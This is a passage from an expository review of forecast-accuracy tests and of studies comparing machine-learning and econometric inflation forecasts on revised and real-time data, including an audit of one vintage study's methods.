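Diebold and Mariano took the forecasts as given. This suits comparing two surveys, or a survey with the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, where the researcher cannot see how the forecasters produced their numbers. Most users instead apply the test to models they have fitted themselves. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) objects that the test was "not intended for comparing models" and prefers full-sample comparisons for that purpose. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, because data on them are scarce.

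For fitted models, "equally accurate" has two meanings. Kenneth West's 1996 theory concerns *population-level* accuracy, which is how well the models would forecast with their true coefficients. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's 2006 theory concerns *finite-sample* accuracy, which is how well the models forecast with coefficients estimated from limited data.

A larger model can be more accurate than a smaller one at the true coefficients but less accurate when the coefficients are estimated. Suppose an extra predictor has a true coefficient of 0.05, and that both the predictor and the forecast error have a variance of 1. Including the predictor lowers the expected squared error by 0.05² = 0.0025, but estimating its coefficient from 120 months of data adds about 1/120 = 0.0083. The larger model therefore forecasts worse in practice until the estimation sample reaches about 400 months.

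In *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (2010), Clark and McCracken explain how the two theories treat estimation error. West lets the estimation sample grow without limit, so the estimates approach the true coefficients, and he adds terms to the variance of d̄ to reflect their remaining error. Giacomini and White keep a rolling window of fixed length, so estimation error never disappears and counts as part of each method's performance. Their theory therefore uses Diebold and Mariano's variance formula, and it also covers nested models, Bayesian and nonparametric methods, and data whose distribution changes over time.

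Giacomini and White's definition suits machine learning better. A random forest has no short list of true coefficients at which to compare it with an autoregression. Methods such as ridge and lasso accept some bias to reduce estimation error, which makes sense only because samples are finite. A researcher deciding whether to use such a method wants to know how it performs with its usual window, tuning and refitting.

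The drawback is that the theory requires rolling windows that are short relative to the number of forecasts. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used an expanding window, as many machine-learning studies do. Clark and McCracken's simulations showed little practical difference between the two kinds of window, but they used linear regressions. Repeating the comparison with a rolling window would be a useful check, though its result would apply only to that window length, because a method that needs 40 years of data could lose with ten.

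### Nested models

Many studies compare a benchmark autoregression with a model that adds other predictors. The larger model *nests* the benchmark because the two are the same when the extra coefficients are zero. If the extra predictors are useless, the two models give identical forecasts at their true coefficients. Every loss difference is then zero, so the variance is also zero and West's theory does not apply.

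With estimated coefficients the forecasts do differ, and the larger model is at a disadvantage. Let f₁ be the benchmark's forecast, f₂ the larger model's, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. Since e₂ = e₁ − (f₂ − f₁),

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)².

If the extra predictors are useless, nothing in the model's data helps to predict e₁, so the term 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) averages zero. The squared term always counts against the larger model. The average loss difference is therefore below zero even under the null hypothesis, and the usual test almost never finds an improvement. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, simulated such comparisons and found that a test at the 5 percent level rejected a true null in 0 to 3 percent of samples.

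Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed adding the squared term back:

adjusted d = e₁² − e₂² + (f₂ − f₁)².

Suppose the benchmark always forecasts 2.0 percent growth, the larger model forecasts 2.4, and growth is equally likely to be 1.0 or 3.0. The loss difference is −0.96 when growth is 1.0 and +0.64 when it is 3.0, an average of −0.16. The adjustment adds 0.16 to each value, giving −0.80 and +0.80, which average zero. The researcher then calculates the usual statistic from the adjusted values and compares it with the one-sided threshold of 1.645.

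A significant Clark–West result shows that the extra predictors carry information about the outcome, but not that the larger model forecast better. If the average loss difference is −0.02 and the average adjustment is 0.10, the adjusted average is +0.08, which may be significant even though the benchmark had the smaller errors. This is why a significance star sometimes appears next to an RMSFE ratio above 1.

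Clark and McCracken's 2010 survey describes an alternative for linear models, the *bootstrap*. The researcher generates many artificial samples from the benchmark, so that the extra predictors are useless by construction, and rejects the null if the actual statistic exceeds 95 percent of the statistics computed from those samples. With machine-learning methods, it may be unclear whether the models are nested. A lasso, for example, becomes the benchmark whenever its penalty removes every extra predictor. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, do not need to know this in advance because they add a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

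### When agencies revise the data

These tests assume that each figure has a single value. Clark and McCracken (2009) examine what happens when the test uses data vintages and end-of-sample estimation.

For models that are not nested, West had shown that estimation error does not affect the test if the researcher uses squared errors both to fit the models and to score them. The fitted coefficient then approaches the value that minimizes the expected squared error, and near a minimum small mistakes cost very little. Noise revisions break this link. In the earlier example with noisy first releases, an autoregression with coefficient a has an expected squared error of

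5 − 6.4a + 5a²

when predicting the next first release. The minimum is at 0.64, where an estimate that is 0.05 off in either direction adds only 0.01. But end-of-sample estimation centres on 0.8. There, an estimate that is 0.05 too high adds 0.09 to the expected squared error, and one that is 0.05 too low subtracts 0.07. Estimation error now affects the measured accuracy directly, and the standard formula leaves it out.

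Under news the minimum stays where it was, so the usual result survives. When some of the revisions are noise, Clark and McCracken replace the variance with

Ω = S_dd + 2[1 − ln(1 + π)/π] × (F B S_dh + F B S_hh B F′),

and the statistic is √P × d̄/√Ω, where P is the number of forecasts. The terms are:

- S_dd, the sum γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … from the Diebold–Mariano statistic
- π, the number of forecasts divided by the size of the first estimation sample
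- F, the slope of the expected loss difference with respect to the coefficients, which is zero under news
- B, the inverse of the matrix of the predictors' average squares and cross-products
- S_hh, the long-run variance of the regression error times the predictors, which together with B determines how imprecise the coefficients are
- S_dh, the covariance between those products and the loss differences

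The factor in front of the parentheses is 0.21 when there are a quarter as many forecasts as initial observations, 0.61 when the numbers are equal and 0.90 when there are twice as many forecasts. The covariance term can be negative, so the correction may be zero or even reduce the variance.

Noise has a stronger effect on nested models. At the true coefficients the loss differences are still zero, but estimation error now moves them in proportion to its size. An expanding-window estimate changes little from one forecast origin to the next, so its error pushes the loss differences in the same direction for years. The standard formula leaves out most of this persistence, so the statistic grows in magnitude without limit as the sample gets longer. Because it is positive in half of all samples, a one-sided test eventually rejects a true null half of the time. In a simple simulation with 100 initial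 observations, the standard 5 percent test rejected a true null 21 percent of the time with 10 forecasts and 43 percent with 400.

The corrected statistic for nested models keeps only the estimation part of the variance:

Ω = 2[1 − ln(1 + π)/π] × F (B₂ − J B₁ J′) S_hh (B₂ − J B₁ J′) F′.

B₁ and B₂ are the B matrices of the small and large models, and J pads the smaller one with zeros. F and S_hh now refer to the large model alone. The statistic follows the normal distribution, so the researcher needs no special tables. In the simple simulation, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 6 percent of the time at every sample length.

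Simulations with revisions closer to those of US data gave less clear-cut results. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which a 5 percent test rejected a true null for forecasts one quarter ahead.

| Comparison | Test | 20 forecasts | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not nested, very large noise | Standard | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| | Corrected | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Not nested, realistic noise | Standard | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
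| | Corrected | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Nested, realistic noise | Standard | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | Corrected | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

With realistic noise, the correction makes little difference for non-nested models. For nested models, the standard test rejects too rarely and the corrected one too often. One possible reason is that Ω can be zero or close to it even when revisions contain noise. Clark and McCracken advise looking at both kinds of test.

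Revisions also make real improvements harder to detect. With 40 forecasts and a useful extra predictor, a test designed for nested models detected the improvement in 71 percent of samples without revisions and in 27 percent of samples with noisy revisions.

Clark and McCracken applied the tests to forecasts of US inflation made with the Philadelphia Fed's vintages for 1970–2003. They compared a model that used GDP growth with one that used the output gap, the distance of output from its trend. For forecasts one year ahead in 1985–2003, the GDP growth model had the smaller mean squared error when measured against first releases, 0.67 compared with 0.94. The standard statistic was −1.88, which is significant at the 10 percent level, but the corrected statistic was −1.19, which is not. The correction changed the conclusion in the same way for each of the four releases they used as the outcome.

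They also compared the GDP growth model with an autoregression that it nests. Over the whole period, adding GDP growth cut the mean squared error one year ahead from 2.23 to 1.64, and the correction raised the test statistic from 1.67 to 5.03. The evidence convincingly favors the GDP growth model, but the value of 5.03 probably overstates the strength of that evidence, since the corrected nested test rejected too often in the simulations.

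The theory needs strong assumptions. The models must be linear regressions fitted by least squares on an expanding window. Each figure must become final after a small, fixed number of revisions with stable properties, which rules out benchmark revisions. *Bootstrapping out-of-sample predictability tests with real-time data* (Gonçalves, McCracken and Yao, 2024) avoids the variance formula but keeps most of these assumptions. Its method creates artificial data by drawing blocks of neighbouring periods at random. Each period's early and final figures are drawn together, so the artificial data keep the shape of the data triangle.

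In their simulations of non-nested models, this bootstrap rejected a true null in 3 to 5 percent of samples, compared with 5 to 11 percent for the Diebold–Mariano test. Annual revisions can make it reject a true null too often. In a test for biased forecasts from a model that used the value two periods back, an annual revision raised the false rejection rate from 6 percent to 11 percent with quarterly data and 16 percent with monthly data. For a model that used only the latest value, the rates with annual revisions were 5 and 7 percent.

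Neither method covers random forests or neural networks. Giacomini and White's approach looks like the natural choice for these in a vintage test, because it treats the loss differences as data, regardless of how they arose. But in 2010 Clark and McCracken listed tests of finite-sample accuracy with real-time data as an unsolved problem.

### Many models and many series

If a researcher tests 20 models that are no better than the benchmark, each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent when the tests are independent. Reporting only the best model is *data snooping*, and so is searching over window lengths or starting dates. To keep the chance of any false finding across these 20 tests at 5 percent, the best model's one-sided test statistic would have to exceed 2.80 instead of 1.645.

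Competing models usually make similar errors, so their statistics are correlated and the right threshold is lower than it would be if they were independent. Halbert White's *reality check* of 2000 uses resampled data to find how large the best model's lead would be if no model were better than the benchmark. Peter Hansen modified it in 2005 so that adding very poor models has less effect on the result. According to Clark and McCracken's survey, both methods are for models that do not nest the benchmark, which excludes many comparisons with an autoregression.

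The *model confidence set*, which Hansen and co-authors proposed in 2011, needs no benchmark. The researcher tests whether all the models are equally accurate, drops the worst one if the test rejects equal accuracy, and repeats this until it no longer rejects. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the Diebold–Mariano test for pairs of models and the model confidence set for larger groups. A large final set usually means the data cannot separate the models, even if some are quite poor.

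*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* tests four machine-learning models at each horizon against whichever of two traditional models had the smaller error. Choosing the benchmark after seeing the errors favours the benchmark, because part of its lead over the other traditional model may be luck. By contrast, testing four models at several horizons favours machine learning by giving it several chances to win.

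Studies that use large panels often report the number of series for which a new model is significantly better. Suppose a model beats the benchmark at the 5 percent level for 12 of 100 series. Chance alone would produce about 5. If the series were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be 2.2, and 12 would be strong evidence. But the same recession affects employment, output and spending at once. If significant results for any two series have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 10, and 12 significant results would not be unusual. The count also leaves out the size of the gains and the series for which the model was worse.

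A joint test has to account for correlation between series. One simple way is to divide each series' loss difference by the benchmark's mean squared error for that series, average the results across all series at each date, and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting sequence. The variance of this sequence then reflects the movements that the series share. If the scaled loss differences have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.2, averaging over 100 series cuts the standard error by 54 percent relative to a single series, so the joint test can detect gains too small to show up in any one series. The simplest safeguard for a claim about a particular series chosen from the 100 is to divide the 5 percent level by 100, which raises the two-sided threshold from 1.96 to 3.48.

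### How small a gain a test can detect

The precision of a comparison depends on how similar the two forecasts are. Let both errors follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Since

e₁² − e₂² = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ + e₂),

and the two factors are independent, the variance of the loss difference is 2(1 − ρ) × 2(1 + ρ) = 4(1 − ρ²).

Twenty-five years of monthly forecasts, a little less than the whole FRED-MD archive, give n = 300. With ρ = 0.95, the loss difference has a standard deviation of 0.62, and its average has a standard error of 0.036. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors, or 0.10. With that difference, the better model has a mean squared error of 0.90 instead of 1 and an RMSFE about 5 percent lower.

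For growth over the next 12 months, the overlap makes the sum of the autocovariances about eight times γ₀, so 300 forecasts are about as informative as 37 independent ones. The table gives the smallest reduction in RMSFE that the test would detect 80 percent of the time.

| Correlation of the two models' errors | One month ahead | Growth over the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 33% |
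| 0.90 | 7% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7% |

The larger entries are rough because the formula treats the two error variances as nearly equal. Many published accuracy gains are only 1 to 5 percent. With 300 monthly forecasts, a test can reliably detect a 3 percent gain one month ahead only if the two models' errors have a correlation of at least about 0.98. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many forecasts, or a century of monthly data.

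Gonçalves and colleagues compared forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters from the Blue Chip survey and an autoregression, for 1997–2019. The survey's RMSFE was 17.5 percent lower, though this overstates its advantage because the survey had slightly later data than the model. The bootstrap P value was 0.32, but an insignificant result like this is weak evidence that the forecasts are equally good.

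Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* counts how often a test rejects in favour of the wrong model. If the true difference is only half a standard error, a two-sided 5 percent test rejects in about 8 percent of samples, and about one in eleven of those rejections favours the worse model.

### Unstable accuracy and extreme months

The Diebold–Mariano test compares forecasters' average accuracy over the whole period. If a model is better by 0.3 for 150 months and worse by 0.3 for the next 150, the average difference is zero and the test detects nothing. Splitting the sample where the advantage seems to change would be another form of data snooping. Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's *fluctuation test* (2010) calculates the statistic over a moving window and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. Fossati's *Testing for State-Dependent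 Predictive Ability* (2017) allows a model's advantage to depend on the state of the economy, such as expansion or recession, even if the researcher doesn't know when the state changes. He finds that his test improves on existing ones for real-time forecasts of US output growth.

When volatility changes over time, average squared error gives more weight to turbulent years. In Clark and McCracken's one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts, scored on first releases, the model with GDP growth had a mean squared error of 3.8 in 1970–1984 and 0.9 in 1985–2003. The first 60 quarters account for 77 percent of the total squared error. The average difference in loss between this model and the output gap model has a standard error of 0.173 over all 136 quarters but 0.044 over the 76 quarters from 1985. Adding the earlier years makes the comparison less precise because the volatile period dominates the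 average. Reporting the two periods separately avoids this problem.

*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) examines the more extreme case in which loss differences have no finite variance. The standard thresholds assume a finite variance, and without one a 5 percent test can reject a true null up to 70 percent of the time. The paper derives the correct distribution of the statistic and a test based on *subsampling*, which recalculates the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data. For risk forecasts of emerging-market exchange rates, this test and the standard one give substantively different conclusions.

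A few extreme values can also mislead the ordinary test. In the pandemic example from the previous section, the rival had a steady advantage with very little variation through February 2020, so a test ending then would have produced a very high statistic. With April 2020 included, the statistic is −0.84. When one month dominates the data, it determines both the average and its standard error, so the statistic ends up close to 1 or −1 however large that month's error was. The test is therefore likely to give sharply different results with and without the extreme months, and neither P value is reliable if such months recur every few decades.

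## What comparisons of machine learning and econometric models have found

For a long time, economists found it hard to beat simple forecasts of inflation. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported that several versions of the *Phillips curve*, which predicts inflation from unemployment, did no better over 1984–2000 than assuming inflation would stay where it was. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, found that machine-learning methods with many predictors beat the simple forecasts, and that a random forest did best.

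### Random forests and US inflation

In a 2019 working paper, Medeiros and colleagues ran a latest-data test using the January 2016 vintage of FRED-MD. They kept the 122 series with complete data from January 1960 to December 2015. The models had up to 508 predictors, made up of four lags of each series and of four summary factors, plus past inflation. The researchers forecast the monthly change in consumer prices one to twelve months ahead for 1990–2015, with a separate model for each horizon. They used rolling windows of about 30 years for forecasts of the 1990s and about 41 years for later ones. They added up the monthly forecasts to predict total inflation over the next 3, 6 and 12 months.

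The table shows RMSFE relative to a random walk. The stochastic volatility model is Stock and Watson's 2007 inflation model, which Faust and Wright also tested.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| Stochastic volatility model | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
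| Factor model | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Boosted trees | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

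Medeiros and colleagues say that the gains reach 30 percent in mean squared error. Their tables show a reduction of about that size in RMSFE, which would halve the mean squared error. But much of it reflects the weakness of the random walk as a forecast of monthly inflation. If σ² is the variance of monthly inflation and ρ the correlation between two months h apart, the random walk's expected squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ), while always forecasting the average gives σ². In 1990–2015, the correlation was 0.42 at a lag of one month but averaged only about 0.01 at lags of 2 to 36 months. Beyond the first month, then, always forecasting the period's average would give an RMSFE of about 1/√2, or 0.71, relative to the random walk. The forest's average ratio for 2 to 12 months ahead is 0.72.

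The random forest was about as accurate as a constant forecast equal to average inflation over the 26 years from 1990. Nobody knew that average in 1990, so this is a real achievement, but it suggests that the forest gained little more from its 508 predictors at those horizons. Averaged over the twelve monthly horizons, the forest's root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is about 8 percent below the autoregression's and only 2 percent below that of ridge regression, which is linear.

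The forest's advantage is much larger for total inflation over a year, where its error is 37 percent below the autoregression's. A small bias in the autoregression could explain part of this. Monthly inflation had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, so forecasting 0.1 points too high every month would raise the monthly RMSFE only from about 0.27 to 0.29. Over a year the same bias adds up to 1.2 points, as much as the standard deviation of 12-month inflation. Even in 2015, the autoregression's estimation window included the high inflation of the 1970s, so its forecasts probably returned to an average that was too high. Comparing the forest with an autoregression estimated on a ten-year window would show how much of its advantage comes from adapting to lower inflation.

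Medeiros and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the forest's variable selection from that of its nonlinearity. For total inflation over a year, linear regressions on the variables the forest chose had a ratio of 0.94, while a forest restricted to the variables adaptive lasso chose had a ratio of 0.80. The full forest had a ratio of 0.77, so nonlinearity mattered more than variable selection at that horizon. One month ahead, the linear regressions did best, with a ratio of 0.81.

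The forest's lead was larger in recessions, but only 34 of the 312 months were recession months, and most of the differences in those months were not significant. Its lead over the stochastic volatility model for 12-month inflation has a P value of 0.07.

### The same methods on archived vintages

Medeiros and colleagues repeated part of the exercise with historical data vintages for 2001–2015. They also report results from the latest data for the same years, so the two can be compared directly. The monthly columns below show the ratios averaged over all twelve horizons.

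| Method | Monthly, latest data | Monthly, vintages | 12-month total, latest data | 12-month total, vintages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Stochastic volatility model | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Ridge | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The benchmarks hardly change, as expected for a target that BLS barely revises. The forest's monthly advantage over the autoregression shrinks from about 9 percent to 6 percent. Adaptive lasso loses its advantage and does worse than the autoregression at 14 of 15 horizons. Its ratio five months ahead is 1.56, which suggests a few very bad forecasts, but its typical errors, measured by the median absolute deviation, also grew, so outliers alone don't explain the decline. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that machine-learning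 methods clearly beat the benchmarks in real time, which is true of the forest and mostly true of ridge but not of adaptive lasso.

A likely reason is that adaptive lasso relies on a few series. If an agency later revises one of them heavily, or its newest value is unusual, the forecast moves with it. The forest averages 500 trees, and each split can use only a random third of the predictors, so no single series has much influence. The vintages also contain different series from the 2016 file. This may explain why the forest's ratio for 12-month inflation improved from 0.74 to 0.65, since less accurate data alone should not help it.

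Beck and Wolf (2026), in *Forecasting inflation with the hedged random forest*, tested forecasts on the March 2025 vintage alone because the main results of the earlier study had not changed qualitatively in real time. This is reasonable for random forests, the method they study, but would be a poor argument for a method that selects a few predictors. The earlier study's real-time check also ended in 2015, before the largest inflation shock in forty years.

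### The pandemic and the inflation of 2021–22

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, replicated the main results of Medeiros and colleagues and extended the comparison to many more machine-learning methods, to Canada and the United Kingdom, and to US data up to October 2022. In this wider comparison, other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. The random forest forecast poorly in 2020–2022, when a stochastic volatility model and some gradient boosting methods did better. *Gradient boosting* adds small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors.

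There was already a sign of this in the original results, where boosted trees had a lower error than the forest for 12-month inflation (0.71 against 0.77). The wider comparison does not show how these methods would have done with the data available at the time, at least outside the US. The replication files, described in the *README for data and replication of The Benefits of Forecasting Inflation*, contain one data set for each of the other two countries, both from March 2022.

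The forest may have failed because it cannot forecast a value above the highest in its training data. In the 30 years to mid-2021, 12-month inflation never exceeded 5.6 percent, so a forest trained on 12-month inflation over that window could not have predicted the 9 percent of June 2022. Forecasting monthly changes loosens this limit, because prices did rise by more than 1 percent in some months of the window, though never for many months in a row.

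Beck and Wolf's *hedged random forest* might help with this problem. It replaces the equal weights on the trees with weights estimated from each tree's past errors, with recent errors counting more. It also allows negative weights, so the forecast can lie outside the range of past outcomes. They report that it consistently beats the standard forest for US and Swiss inflation from 1990 to March 2025. However, they used hindsight to choose how to forecast annual inflation. They compared direct forecasts with compounded forecasts of monthly changes, using their own method over the same test period, and used compounding for the rest of the study because it did better.

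*Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models with four sets of predictors, before and after March 2020. Here too, no model consistently performs best, although tree-based methods do better under some conditions.

### A vintage test under audit

Agyekum and Obese tested whether machine learning still outperforms the Phillips curve in real time, with data up to 2026. They refitted eight models every month to forecast 12-month consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, using nine predictors built from six US series. In the real-time version, each row of training data contains the predictors as they stood when BLS first published that month's consumer prices. The revised version uses today's figures. Each cell below shows the RMSFE in percentage points, with real-time predictors first and revised predictors second.

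| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| Linear regression on all nine predictors | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |

No model beat the random walk three months ahead. Six months ahead, boosting's error of 0.907 was 30 percent below the random walk's 1.292 and 35 percent below the Phillips curve's. But the difference from the Phillips curve was only weakly significant, with a P value of 0.097 in the Diebold–Mariano test. None of the other eleven comparisons between machine learning and the Phillips curve reached the 10 percent level, and twelve tests of equally good models would produce 1.2 such results on average. That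 such a large difference was only weakly significant suggests that a few months account for most of it. Forecast errors rose sharply for all models from 2021.

Agyekum and Obese conclude that hindsight does not explain machine learning's advantage. Several features of the paper affect how much to trust that conclusion and the boosting result.

The size of their revisions suggests that growth was calculated across base years. Revisions to annual GDP growth have a standard deviation of 4.5 points and a maximum of 15.1, and the GDP triangle can produce a revision close to that maximum in size. Dividing the first release for the first quarter of 2014 by the first release for the first quarter of 2013 gives growth of 16.0 percent. Growth within the 2014Q4 vintage was 1.9 percent, so the "revision" is −14.1 points.

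The average and standard deviation of the GDP revisions also fit this explanation. BEA changed the base year in 2003, 2009, 2013, 2018 and 2023. Each change would distort annual growth for four quarters, so together they would affect about 20 of the 105 quarters since 2000. If each raised the level of GDP by 10 percent, the average revision would be −1.9 points and the standard deviation 3.9. Agyekum and Obese report −1.8 and 4.5, and differences in the size of the five changes would raise the standard deviation above 3.9. Revisions to payroll growth and consumer price inflation, which have no such changes of base, have standard deviations of only 0.4 and 0.1 points.

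The revision statistics therefore very likely mix base years. The models' inputs may do so too, but this is less certain. The paper defines the real-time predictors by a single date, which would be correct if the program took both the current and the year-ago value as of that date. But the linear regression on all nine predictors did much worse with real-time data, while the models without GDP or PCE prices hardly changed. Inputs that mix base years would produce this pattern, although ordinary revisions could contribute to it. Recalculating each growth rate within a single vintage would settle whether the inputs are affected.

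Agyekum and Obese measured how much each predictor moved the random forest's three-month forecasts. With revised data, PCE inflation moved them by 0.78 points on average and consumer price inflation by 0.22. With real-time data, the figures were 0.04 and 0.83. The forest relied mainly on current inflation in both cases, but switched between two similar measures of it. The base-year error alone could explain the switch.

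Publication delays may have contributed. BEA publishes PCE prices for a month about two weeks after BLS publishes consumer prices, so the month's PCE figure was not yet available on the date that defines each real-time row, but the revised version includes it. A release-lag test would separate this effect from the effect of revisions.

Both versions are trained and scored on today's revised inflation figures, which were not available at the forecast origins. This hardly matters for consumer prices. Revisions to 12-month inflation have a standard deviation of 0.095 points, which adds about 0.009 to the mean squared error, and the smallest mean squared error in the three-month results is 0.65. The same design would be a serious flaw in a test on GDP or payrolls.

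**Training rows.** A more important question is which past outcomes the models were trained on. According to the paper, each model used "only the training observations available up to that point". This could mean rows whose outcome was known, or all rows whose predictors were known. Under the second reading, the models would have been trained on outcomes from after the forecast origin, the same error as in the earlier December 2007 direct forecast example. The newest leaked outcome would share 11 of its 12 monthly price changes with the inflation rate the model was forecasting.

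The results give some reason to suspect that leaked outcomes helped boosting. When the forecast horizon lengthened from three to six months, the random walk's mean squared error rose by 155 percent and the forest's by 93 percent, but boosting's rose by only 8 percent. Leaked outcomes would help a flexible model most, especially at longer horizons. The forest's trees had at most four levels and at least five months at each end point, which limits how closely the forest can fit single months. The paper lists no such minimum for boosting.

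There is also evidence against a leak, because boosting did worse than the random walk three months ahead, even though leaked rows would have included an outcome only one month before the target. Boosting may instead have handled 2021–22 better than the other models, as some boosting methods did in the study by Naghi and colleagues. Agyekum and Obese provide their code, so a reader could drop the last h rows at each origin and check whether the gain remains. Until someone does this, the six- and twelve-month results for boosting are provisional.

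The paper gives February 2007 as the first forecast month, but its data requirements imply a start in 2012 or later. The data start in January 2000, a month can enter them only after 84 months of vintage history, and the models then need 60 months of training data. February 2007 to March 2026 also spans 230 months, but the paper reports 208 forecasts at the three-month horizon, and its mention of "roughly 150" refits fits a later start better. If forecasts began in 2012, the sample leaves out the financial crisis, and the inflation of 2021–22 has even more weight.

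A case study of the inflation peak has a similar problem. It gives March 2022 as the target month, with inflation of 8.98 percent, but inflation peaked in June. March must be the month of the latest data, because the random walk's forecast of 8.56 percent is about the March rate.

In one comparison by Agyekum and Obese, between the real-time and revised versions of support vector regression, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is about 394,000. They rightly disregard it and attribute it to nearly identical errors. However, the two RMSFEs are 1.678 and 1.667, so the loss differences are not close to zero on average. More likely, the variance estimate was negative and the program replaced it with a tiny positive number. Their formula adds the autocovariances without weights, which often gives negative estimates in samples of this kind.

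The results for the simple models do not depend on any of the doubtful inputs. They confirm that the random walk is hard to beat three months ahead and that data vintages matter little when forecasting consumer price inflation from its own past values.

### Other targets and countries

Most tests of machine learning on historical data vintages forecast inflation. Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017) ran an early one for Brazil, using only information available at each forecast origin. The best method, ahead of the random forest, was *complete subset regression*, which averages many small linear regressions, each on a different combination of predictors. The data included daily surveys of inflation expectations, which may have left a nonlinear method less room to improve the forecasts.

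Silva (2020), in *Nowcasting GDP with Machine Learning Models*, compared machine-learning estimates of current-quarter US GDP growth with those of a dynamic factor model, the standard tool for this task. The most promising method selected the series that help to predict GDP and then summarized them in a few factors. It beat the standard model at some points in the quarter but not at others. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2022), cited by Agyekum and Obese, nowcast GDP with archived vintages and news text and found that the choice of vintage can affect which predictors look useful.

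Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, combines the two approaches by using a random forest to determine how the coefficients of a linear equation change over time. He reports clear gains over many alternatives and says the model predicts the sharp rise in unemployment in 2008. He designed it more than a decade later, so the result shows that the model can reproduce such a rise, but not that a forecaster in 2007 would have chosen it.

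The table sets out the main comparisons. A positive gain means that the machine-learning method had a lower RMSFE than the benchmark.

| Study and target | Kind of test | Forecast years | Benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medeiros and colleagues, US consumer prices | Latest-data | 1990–2000 | Stochastic volatility model | Forest: 8% one month ahead, 13% over 12 months |
| Same | Latest-data | 2001–2015 | Same | Forest: 12% and 17% |
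| Same | Vintage | 2001–2015 | Same | Forest: 9% and 25%; adaptive lasso: 4% and −28% |
| Naghi and colleagues, US consumer prices | Extension of the latest-data test | 2020–2022 | Same kind of model | Forest less accurate; some boosting methods did better than the forest |
| Beck and Wolf, US and Swiss inflation | Latest-data | 1990–2025 | Standard random forest | Hedged forest consistently more accurate |
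| Agyekum and Obese, US consumer prices | Vintage, with the problems above | From 2007 or 2012 to 2025–26 | Random walk | Boosting: −8% at 3 months, 30% at 6, 39% at 12 |
| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, US unemployment | Latest-data | 1980–2017 | Autoregression | Kernel method with factors: 6% at 1 month, 18% at 12 |

### Strictness, horizon and turbulent years

Ahmed asks how much of forecasting models' apparent gains comes from data revisions that were not yet available at the forecast date. For inflation, this depends more on the method than on the target. On archived vintages, a random forest kept most of its advantage, while adaptive lasso lost all of its own. Since BLS hardly revises consumer prices, the loss must come from revisions to the predictors, which most affect methods that rely on only a few of them. Revisions should matter more for GDP or payrolls, where both the target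 and its past values are revised, but the largest comparison for output and employment, by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, used revised data throughout.

The forecast horizon matters at least as much as how strict the evaluation is. Machine learning improves little on econometric models one to three months ahead and more at six months to a year. This holds for unemployment as well as inflation, and on revised data as well as vintages. At these longer horizons, a benchmark estimated on a long window can also be most wrong about the average, leaked future data can improve measured accuracy most because outcomes overlap, and tests have the fewest independent observations. Large gains at 12 months therefore need more checking than small gains at one month, even when the large gains are real.

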